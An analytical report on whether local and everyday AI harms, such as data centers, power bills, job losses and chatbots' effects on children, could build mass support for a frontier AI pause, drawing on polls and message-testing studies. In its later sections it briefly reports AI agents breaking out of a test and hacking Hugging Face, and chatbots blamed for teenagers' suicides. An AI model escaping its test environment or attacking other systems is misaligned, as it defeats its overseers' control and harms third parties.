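# Local and everyday harms as a basis for mass opposition to AI

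## The gap between public worry about AI and protest against it

Protest against artificial intelligence (AI) has grown out of two different fears. Some campaigners worry about the risk that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans, and they want companies to stop building more capable models. Others object to present harms that they attribute to AI, such as a higher power bill, lost work or a child hurt by a chatbot. Unease about AI is common in the United States. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI politics publication Transformer, cites an NBC News poll in which voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. But few people who are uneasy about AI have joined a protest to halt its development.

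Two figures from 2026 illustrate the gap. On 21 November, PauseAI, an international group that campaigns for a halt, held what it described as its largest rally so far. Around 1,000 people came, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 American data center projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. Techstrong IT describes Data Center Watch as a project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm.

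One figure is the attendance at a single event, while the other is a number of construction projects, and a few dozen persistent neighbors can be enough to stall a project. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence of a gap in effect than of a gap in turnout. On turnout, a pause supporter who joined a San Francisco march in March 2026 supposed in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* that people with other motives, such as opposition to data centers, had held larger protests against AI.

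### What a frontier pause is and who demands it

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. A frontier pause is a halt, by law, treaty or agreement, to building models more capable than today's. People could keep using existing models.

PauseAI has reworded its proposal. PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", an OpenAI model from 2023. PauseAI (2025) asked for a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems", wording that does not go out of date when a company releases a stronger model. In both versions, the pause would last until developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI wants individual countries, above all the United States, to act at once. It wants the pause to be global because, it concedes, no country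 or company will hold back for long while its rivals keep training.

Lawyers and researchers have sketched international limits on AI development. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty that would limit compute, the computing power used to build a model. States would agree not to develop AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", and the draft sets a separate "Danger Threshold" for regulation. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes an international body to prevent superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human ability. The body would monitor AI development, enforce bans on large-scale training and restrict some research. Scher acknowledges that inspectors would have trouble telling dangerous work from harmless work.

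Three groups make most of the demands for a halt. According to Wikipedia's *PauseAI*, the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and it now has national branches. The British branch's director, Joseph Miller, told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that the branch began with two people outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI, a separate group, has demanded that the US government shut down OpenAI.

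Stop the AI Race, based in San Francisco, has a narrower demand. It wants the head of every major AI laboratory to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. Futurism quoted its organizer Michaël Trazzi, who had earlier gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, as telling reporters that the danger lay in AI that can automate AI research and improve itself. Trazzi later called on San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city.

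### Data centers, training and inference

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies use data centers to train, deploy and maintain AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the largest American technology companies have set aside a record $725 billion for capital spending in 2026, most of it for data centers.

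These sites are so large in large part because of training, the computing that creates a model. A language model consists largely of a very long list of numbers. During training, a program predicts what comes next in a passage of text, measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. For a frontier model, developers divide the work among many thousands of specialized chips. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them close together on fast connections, and a site like that can need as much electricity as a city.

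Inference is the computing that runs the finished model for its users. The model's numbers stay fixed, and it only calculates a response to each request. A single response takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but many millions of people send requests every day, so inference also fills large data centers. The same data center can be used for both training and inference.

Two people who both say they want to stop AI may be asking for quite different laws. A frontier pause would stop certain training runs and leave inference alone. A data center moratorium, which is a temporary legal stop to approving or building new data centers, would hold up new buildings whatever their owners meant to compute in them. It would leave existing ones running, along with any frontier training inside them. A neighbor who hears the cooling fans has no reason to care whether the chips are used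 for training or inference.

### Grievances and what becomes of them

People who study protest define a grievance as a harm that people feel, think unfair and blame on someone. In an earlier Fortune (2026) article, a resident named Lorraine McAvoy complained that when a data center requires improvements to the electricity grid, "the consumers of the utility" pay for them and the developer does not. Her complaint has all three elements. Pause campaigners also blame someone for extinction risk, but nobody has yet felt that harm.

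Salience is how highly people rank an issue's importance against other issues, which differs from whether they say it worries them. A voter may tell a pollster that AI frightens her and then choose a candidate because of rents. Salience also differs from approval. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the public disliked Insulate Britain's blockades of major roads, but researchers at Social Change Lab credit the group with greatly raising the profile of home insulation.

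A siting fight is a dispute over whether a company may build a particular facility in a particular place, as when residents ask a county board to refuse a permit for a data center behind a school. Scale shift occurs when separate local protests become a coordinated campaign at a higher level, such as a state or nation. Data Center Watch (2026) described the beginnings of such a shift, reporting that statewide organizations and national advocates on energy, water and land use were joining the local groups.

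Goal displacement occurs when an organization replaces its original aim with another, often one that is easier to win or that keeps the organization going. This would happen to a group seeking a treaty to pause AI development if it took up county data center bans because counties can be persuaded, then stopped mentioning the treaty after a few victories.

### How a local complaint could become a demand for a pause

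Some campaigners think that present harms can supply the numbers that extinction risk has so far failed to attract. Their hypothesis has four steps:

1. A concrete harm recruits people who would not have joined a protest about future AI.
2. Those people form organizations, or join existing ones.
3. The organizations meet others that have different complaints about AI.
4. The combined movement takes up a frontier pause as a shared demand.

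Transformer's article on "normies", an insider's word for people outside the AI safety community, makes the case that everyday harms can be the basis for mass opposition to AI. In it, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He calls these symptoms of a deeper problem, a set of investors and executives who answer to nobody, and he thinks extinction campaigners are fighting the same problem from another angle. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the general public, cares most about that risk but says "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". The article gives the example of an imagined Ohio family that already has several reasons to join the protests: the father is uneasy about new AI rules at work, a data center is going up behind the school,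 and nobody quite knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT.

The climate movement is the usual model. Its campaigners tied immediate harms such as traffic pollution to a distant global one, and Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the movement's many groups and tactics hold together because they agree on one goal, to slow and reverse warming. The comparison makes the AI hypothesis look somewhat stronger than it is. Car exhaust and global warming come from burning the same fuel, so a measure against one often helps with the other, whereas a fairer electricity tariff or a safer chatbot for teenagers does not by itself reduce the risk of extinction. McCoy's argument connects these local harms to that risk only if people blame the power of AI companies in general and not the particular building or product that hurt them.

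One campaign has already tried to connect local and everyday harms to a call for a freeze on AI. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions launched in August 2026, organized a walkout on 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists careers, "backyards", privacy and lives together as things people will not give up, and names Stop the AI Race as a partner alongside National Nurses United and the environmental group Food & Water Watch. Activists rallied across 50 cities and campuses, but only about two dozen stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, some with signs about water, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Because Irreplaceable started with national leaders, its alliance is weak evidence that people in local fights come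 to support a pause on their own.

### Where the chain could break

Worry about AI may not be enough to bring people to protests. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has said its protests are small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Sherman puts more weight on powerlessness. He thinks the public needs more persuading that ordinary people can do something about superintelligence than that it is bad. *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* ("Why worry about AI brings so few people onto the street"; Walsroder Zeitung, 2026) describes a September 2026 rally in Berlin as one of the first of its kind in Germany.

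A harm that draws people into protest may then be remedied. If regulators made developers pay for grid improvements, McAvoy would no longer have grounds for complaint, and frontier AI would carry on as before. Hollywood writers went on strike over AI clauses in their contracts, and a studio can meet such a demand by signing a better contract. This complicates the hypothesis, because the concreteness that helps a present harm recruit protesters also makes it easier to remedy. Each remedy may lead some of them to leave before they meet anyone with a different complaint.

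People may also oppose data centers without opposing AI. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, an earlier survey of the disputes, lists utility bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space as common complaints. A town that blocks a project on those grounds may not mind if it moves to the next county. However, Fortune reported that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centers live near one, so noise from a nearby data center cannot explain most of the opposition. The rest may still not object to AI, since people can worry about power bills or water without living near a data center.

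Even a broad movement against AI could settle on a demand other than a pause. Pull the Plug, a British group that campaigns on present harms, marched with PauseAI in London in February 2026, and PauseAI (2026) presented the march as a call for company heads to back a pause. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, which recruited for the group's own December march, called for democratic oversight and regulation of AI but did not ask for a pause.

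Campaigning on a wider range of concerns could change the pause groups themselves. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement partly because he expects a campaign for everybody's concerns to end up dropping extinction risk. He also thinks the causes that draw crowds, such as data center moratoria, do not necessarily make good policy. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI in any case and that the organized constituencies that take part will shape the law. Transformer adds that extinction already ranks last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll, so it has little prominence to lose. This is a fair answer about legislation, but a weaker one about the groups, which could lose their purpose whatever Congress does. PauseAI US tries to prevent this by welcoming people with any concern about AI, provided they accept its proposed solutions.

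A movement can also lose supporters by widening its list of complaints. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026) wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he joined the July 2026 march because its demand was so precise, and that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

Extinction warnings may also recruit people directly, without any local harm. Foot reported that in September 2026 tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days. They did so after news of AI agents hacking companies and a public warning from Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, that researchers there believed AI could kill everyone. This weakens the assumption that only everyday harms can reach large numbers of people. But signing up takes little effort, and PauseAI's record rally two months later drew only about 1,000 people.

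The hypothesis raises two questions about any particular harm. The first is whether the harm leads large numbers of people to join groups, attend hearings, strike, march or change their votes, rather than only tell pollsters they are concerned. The second is whether those people or their organizations publicly ask for a halt to more capable models. A ban on new data centers, a labor contract or an age limit for chatbots may be worth having, but asking for one of these does not count as asking for that halt.

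## What polls show people worry about

Polls in 2026 put the share of Americans who worry about AI at nearly three-quarters or at less than 1%, depending on the question. Some pollsters ask how people feel about a specific risk, some ask open-ended questions about AI, and some ask where AI ranks among all the problems facing the country. Only the ranking measures salience, which a protest movement needs because marches and hearings compete for people's time with everything else they care about.

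### Three kinds of question

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That figure includes the 35% who answered "somewhat concerned". People could give that answer even if they had never thought about the danger until the question raised it.

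People who describe AI's risks in their own words tend to mention more ordinary ones. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) covers more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025, two-thirds of whom did not trust AI to be safe. Their main reasons were that AI produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that it is not controlled and regulated enough. The last reason overlaps with what pause campaigners say, but people who gave it could equally want better privacy rules.

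Gallup (2026) has the longest-running question for ranking public concerns: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offer no list of answers, and people can name more than one problem. Gallup telephoned 1,200 adults between 1 and 19 July 2026. The government or poor leadership came first with 28%, followed by immigration with 12% and the cost of living with 11%. Fewer than one in 200 gave an answer that Gallup files under "Advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI.

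That result may understate the unrest AI causes. A man who blames a data center for his power bill would probably say "the cost of living", and a laid-off copywriter might say "jobs". Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) argues that voters see AI and high living costs as a single threat from a system rigged for the elite. However, only 1% of Gallup's respondents in July named unemployment or jobs, so few people can have given that answer because they feared losing work to AI.

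### The Seismic survey of five countries

The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 52% worried about their child forming a friendship with an AI and 69% about their child forming a romantic relationship with one. Women and people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned about AI's negative effects than respondents overall. But respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than unemployment, war, mental health and climate change, among others.

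Trippenbach and colleagues use these results to argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, but the concern figures alone do not support this. Their paper reports that around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, as many as worry about relationships and slightly more than worry about jobs. Evidence that everyday harms are better at moving people to act would have to come from elsewhere, such as the paper's experiments with campaign messages.

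### How 60% concern can become a 6% priority

Suppose a pollster asks 100 voters whether losing control of AI concerns them, and 60 say yes. These voters can be just as concerned about rent, war and crime. The pollster then asks each voter for the two issues that matter most. A woman who is uneasy about AI but more worried about her rent and her mother's hospital bills now leaves AI out. If 54 of the 60 leave it out, and none of the other 40 voters choose it, AI is a priority for 6% of voters, even though nobody has changed their mind between the two questions.

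*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents expected extinction but did not rank AI that high, so only about 2% did both.

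About one in 14 of the voters who expected extinction therefore made AI a priority, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. Rounding alone could produce a difference that small. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make voters hardly more likely to treat AI as a leading issue, which is a problem for anyone hoping to build a movement by spreading that belief. The title's "don't care" goes too far, though, because a voter can also care about a third or fourth issue. Jain also thinks opinion could move quickly once people see effects in their own lives, as it did against Republicans after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, which had protected abortion rights.

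### Jobs, children, power bills and extinction

American polls from 2026 cover all the main harms, though their questions differ. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and a Pew Research Center survey, summarized in TechSpot's *Pew survey*, provide figures on jobs. A March YouGov survey included questions about both children and the end of the human race, but they concerned technology in general. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* gives results from a Politico poll on power bills.

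| Harm | What respondents said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | AI is likely to lead to "a decrease in the number of job opportunities for people" | 70% | Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 March 2026 |
| Jobs | AI will lead to fewer jobs | 71% | Pew, 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 adults, via TechSpot |
| Children | Very or somewhat concerned about technology's effect on children's development | 79% | YouGov, March 2026 |
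| Power bills | Most concerned about electricity costs | 29% | Politico poll, via RealClearPolling |
| Extinction | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% | YouGov, March 2026 |
| Extinction | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026 |
| Extinction | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters, via Jain |

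The figure for power bills looks low because respondents had to choose their greatest concern, whereas most of the other questions let them express concern about everything. Electricity costs led in that poll, ahead of blackouts at 24% and job losses at 21%. But including blackouts in the list directs attention to the power supply, so the poll does not show that Americans worry more about their bills than their jobs in general. The figure for children has a different weakness because it includes parents who were thinking of phones and social media.

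Poll results vary most on extinction, because people can be concerned about a danger without thinking it likely, or think it likely without thinking it likelier than other dangers. When YouGov gave people in several Western countries a list of possible causes of human extinction, 9–16% put robots or AI in their top three, while 53–65% included nuclear war.

A poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC allows a fairer comparison because it asked the same people about several aims in the same way. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. Here too, concern about harm to workers did not clearly exceed concern about losing control of AI.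 A truck driver in rural Minnesota told the reporters that his biggest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

People who fear catastrophe may be picturing humans misusing AI rather than a machine acting on its own. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

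### What has changed since 2023

Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about losing control of AI stayed at around 60% between a British government survey in 2023 and the Seismic survey in 2025. Overall unease has also changed little recently. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, compared with 50% a year earlier. TechSpot notes that the share was 37% in 2021, so most of the increase is not recent.

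The middle answer affects these results. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five surveys and notes that 37% of Pew's respondents chose "equally", but negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five.

Worry about jobs has grown faster. In a separate Gallup (2026) survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025 and 75% before that. The Quinnipiac University Poll measured a steeper rise, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

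AI is not among the problems Americans consider most important. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, the technology category did not rise above 1% in any month from April to September 2026. Blue Rose Research, which ranks issues by their importance to voters, placed AI 29th out of 39, but Gizmodo reports that it had risen more than any other issue. These findings are compatible because an issue can move up a long list without becoming the first one people name when they aren't given a list.

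*The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities before the November midterm elections. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) describes a Pew survey in which the economy also ranked first.

AI ranked much higher in an international survey by the research firm Public First, which polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026). The result partly reflects the question, which asked about the coming years and allowed several concerns. It may be a better guide to how salient AI could become than to how salient it is now.

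### Differences by party, age and sex

Republicans and Democrats largely agree that AI is moving too fast. In YouGov's (2026) poll of 9–11 May, 77% of Democrats, 69% of independents and 68% of Republicans said so. They differ more in how strongly they feel. By September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A movement recruits mainly from people with strong feelings, so its members may lean more Democratic than the May poll suggests.

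Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI yet. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. The political scientist Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center finds the lack of polarization striking when the parties disagree about almost everything else.

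Young adults have changed their minds the most. The share of under-30s who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, according to Pew figures cited by TechRadar (2026). Jobs seem to be a large part of the reason. Gallup found that the share of people aged 18 to 29 who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. In YouGov's May poll, young people were more likely than older people to worry about AI replacing jobs they depend on, but also more likely to think that everybody would share in the economic gains.

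The evidence on differences between men and women is more limited. Besides the Seismic survey, it includes the Fox News poll, in which women without a college degree were among the groups most negative about AI, with 60% viewing it unfavorably.

### Support for a pause

Support for a pause ranges from under a third of Americans to nearly two-thirds. The high figure is the share of adults who supported an immediate pause on development until safety is proven, in a survey about expert-level and superhuman AI by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized a well-known open letter calling for a pause. Of these polls, this one is the closest to a question about banning superintelligence. But nearly three-quarters of adults in the survey supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must be willing to agree to both policies, even though one stops development and the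 other lets it continue.

Support for stopping AI development falls when polls offer alternatives. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll with four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing AI development to stopping it.

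Regulation is more popular than either. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also found that voters chose mandatory standards over every alternative they were shown, though the institute campaigns for such rules.

People can support a pause without expecting extinction. Even if all of the 27% of voters who think extinction is likely had backed the Future of Life Institute's version, they would have made up less than half of its supporters. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys were months apart and one covered only registered voters. Some of the other supporters may still want a pause because of extinction risk, since people can want to guard against a disaster they consider unlikely.

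Fear of extinction is also not enough to produce support for a pause. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 38% of adults were very concerned about AI threatening human survival, but only 30% chose to stop development. At least 8% of adults were therefore very concerned but did not choose to stop it. To find out how much the fear adds to support for a pause, a pollster would have to compare people who have it with people who do not. The existing figures suggest that campaigners could win over a worried truck driver without convincing him that extinction is likely, but that he might be just as content with a slowdown or a safety standard.

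## Experiments on which AI harms move people to act

Polls on whether people worry about AI reveal little about what would get them to sign a petition or come to a meeting. Some campaigners and researchers have tested this more directly by showing people statements about different AI harms and recording their responses. Extinction ranked last in both an American test in 2025 and a British one in 2026, but the results differed on jobs. The actions they asked about, such as signing a petition for AI regulation, were also much more modest than demanding a frontier pause.

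### A forced choice between messages

Trippenbach and colleagues, who also reported the Seismic survey of five countries, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for instance by contacting a representative. They wrote three statements of similar length for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

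The method was maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent sees four of the 18 statements, chosen at random, and picks the most and least compelling. Respondents do this 15 times, so each of them sees each statement about three times. They cannot rate everything as very important, as they could in a poll that asked about each harm separately.

Suppose 100 people see the same four statements and choose as follows (the numbers are invented):

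| Statement about | Chose it as most compelling | Chose it as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +15 |
| Weapons | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −40 |

The score is the second column minus the third. The scores add up to zero because each person picks one "most" and one "least". In the real test, the four statements changed from question to question, but each statement appeared about 3,500 times across all respondents, often enough that it appeared alongside every other statement many times.

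Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and children second. The three statements about children also had the most consistent scores, so their exact wording seems to have mattered little. Statements about weapons did moderately well, and respondents were more likely to reject those about inequality, mental health and, above all, extinction. Extinction ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds placed it fourth.

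Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but a ranking alone cannot establish this. Suppose the four statements in the example, each shown on its own, would persuade 12, 11, 10 and 9 people in 100 to sign a petition. Extinction would rank last but still persuade three-quarters as many people as jobs. The order would be the same if the numbers were 12, 6, 2 and 0. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using MaxDiff without a comparison group that saw no message.

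The choice of statements also affects the result. One mental health statement, about an AI that was "a good therapist" until it made the user doubt what was real, lowered the average for its whole theme. Three other statements about extinction might have scored differently, although they would have needed much higher scores to change the result. Staff at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, wrote the statements. They want rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, so they have no obvious wish to play down extinction, but the results support the strategy they argue for.

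Focus groups gave reason to doubt the top of the ranking as well. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own work as a reason for political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone could therefore find a statement about layoffs the most compelling of the four and respond by retraining instead of acting politically.

### A randomized trial in Britain

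Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about AI harms on 3,467 people, covering environmental damage, job losses, surveillance, biased algorithms and extinction, among others. It reported in the activist magazine Waging Nonviolence that environmental harm had the strongest link with willingness to act. Job losses, the harm people mention most often without prompting, ranked much lower, and extinction came last.

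A technology founder gives more detail in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Social Change Lab registered its plan in advance and ran the trial with British adults in March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, arguments about environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The scores compare the arguments with one another and are not percentages of people willing to act.

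Randomization makes some of these findings stronger than others. If Social Change Lab gave each participant one argument at random, the 11 groups would have been alike on average beforehand, so a large difference afterward would be an effect of what they read. Each group would have had about 315 people. With roughly a quarter of a group signing a petition, a gap of less than about seven percentage points between two groups could be due to chance. The order in the middle of the list would therefore be less certain than the top and bottom.

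However, Waging Nonviolence describes environmental impacts as "the strongest predictor of willingness to act", and a predictor can also be an attitude that people already held. Participants who already cared about rivers and power stations may have been more willing to act on any issue. If so, the environmental argument would not necessarily persuade other people to act.

Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety, but this is a correlation because participants were not assigned to feel angry. People who already distrusted technology companies could have been both angrier and more willing to act. To test whether anger causes action, researchers would have to describe the same harm to two groups and word only one of the descriptions to provoke anger.

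More than a quarter of the trial's participants signed an actual petition for AI regulation, according to the LessWrong post. That total covers all participants, so it cannot show which argument led people to sign.

The same organization, Social Change Lab, found that a different issue, autonomous weapons, was the most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. People may see autonomous weapons as the most threatening use of AI without knowing what they could do about them.

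Social Change Lab has an interest in the trial's results. It used them to urge climate organizers and funders to support campaigns against data centers. In a funding proposal on the grants site Manifund, it listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors. According to Waging Nonviolence, over a third of the fund's grants in 2026 have gone to campaigns on data centers and AI. Registering a plan in advance limits how much researchers can adjust their analysis to suit a donor, but they can still write a better argument about water than about superintelligence.

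### Why the two studies disagree about jobs

| Harm | Trippenbach and colleagues, United States, October 2025 | Social Change Lab, Britain, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not tested | 100 (first) |
| Jobs | First | 58 |
| Children | Second | Not tested separately |
| Relationships | Not tested separately | 38 |
| Extinction | Last | 14 (last) |

The results differ partly because the lists did. The American respondents had no environmental statement to choose, so jobs were not compared with the argument that won in Britain. The British participants saw no argument about children and chatbots, which the LessWrong author suspects would have done much better than the one about relationships.

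The studies were also run in different countries and at different times. Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and rising living costs in the United States made job losses feel more immediate to their respondents.

The results probably differ mainly because the tasks did. Respondents who pick the more compelling of several statements are mainly judging how important the problem is, even if the researchers want to know what would make them act. Social Change Lab measured willingness to act. Job losses could score high on the first measure and low on the second if people think, as the American focus groups did, that keeping a job is their own responsibility. This explanation is a guess, but it fits both studies and how readily people bring up jobs without being asked. A union that gave worried employees something to do together might change the result.

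The two studies' agreement about extinction is more convincing because they differ in many other ways. But both studied short written messages, and both date from before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Starting with present harms and moving on to catastrophe

Both studies compared the harms against each other, but a campaigner can talk about several of them in one speech. The opinion research firm Engagious tested this approach in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which listeners turn a dial up or down to show how much they like each line of a script.

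Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script that opens with present harms: jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy. The script then covers the Hugging Face break-in, possible catastrophes, and finally rules that government could impose.

The July script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and warnings of catastrophe no longer struck them as fearmongering. Engagious had expected present harms to make people receptive to warnings about the future, but it had not expected to need a real incident as well.

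The comparison between the two rounds is suggestive, but it is not a controlled experiment because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not believe of themselves, and admitted that the danger sounds like a Hollywood film. To isolate the effect of the incident, it would have needed to randomly assign people to scripts that differed only in that passage. Every group that heard about the break-in had first heard about jobs and children, so the tests cannot show that the present harms were necessary.

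Participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The rules included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, an emergency "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips and more local say over data centers. None of these rules would pause frontier AI development. Participants came closest to a pause with a binding international agreement. Most of the conservative men who worried about China supported it because they did not want the United States to restrain only itself.

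### Explanations for the weakness of extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. One is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defensive, so they hold more tightly to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. Their own results fit this explanation poorly. Statements about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they outperformed the statements about extinction. The theme of children did very well too, even though focus groups discussing it kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers whose suicides their families blamed on chatbots.

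Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, and most people would guess far less. A story in which AI speeds up its own development may therefore seem absurd to them. But disbelief is only part of the problem, because in The Argument's poll, most voters who did expect AI to cause extinction left it out of their top two issues.

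The remaining explanation is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember and engage with information they can relate to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people may find it harder to relate to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which raised public concern about a nuclear war that had never happened. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

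If that reply is right, people may need only a real case they can picture, even if it happened to somebody else. Respondents without children ranked the theme of children second, which points the same way. So does the effect of the Hugging Face story. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an older test, which used stories written with ChatGPT's help in 2023. It suggested that a vivid story about a person can raise concern about AI risks. Extinction messages might then do badly partly because of how campaigners present them.

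Trippenbach and colleagues say they inferred all three mechanisms from research in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that the mechanisms operate with AI. Climate researchers have had mixed results testing a similar idea, that people will do more about a danger if it feels closer.

The LessWrong author credits the paper with a different third explanation, that a story in which everyone dies has nobody to rescue and no role for the listener. This explanation is not in the paper, but it deserves its own test. Social Change Lab makes a related point in Waging Nonviolence, that a data center needs a planning application, a zoning decision and a water permit, and elected officials can refuse them. People who fear extinction have no equivalent local hearing to attend. If this is the real obstacle, pause campaigners will gain less from better wording than from a decision their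 supporters can influence.

### From saying yes to turning up

People are poor judges of what will move them. Ganga Shreedhar of the London School of Economics says in *how climate movements can use social media* that people asked for gentle and polite climate messages. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don't ask*, then worked with the climate group Extinction Rebellion to test messages on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. Urgent instructions and pictures of local flooding worked better. This is a particular problem for MaxDiff surveys, which rely entirely on what people say they find compelling. The field trial does not show that messages about extinction from AI would do better outside a survey, and it measured engagement on Facebook rather than attendance at protests.

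Social Change Lab warned in its Manifund proposal that messages that succeed in a controlled setting might not mobilize people in the real world. It planned to check its results against interviews and the history of earlier movements.

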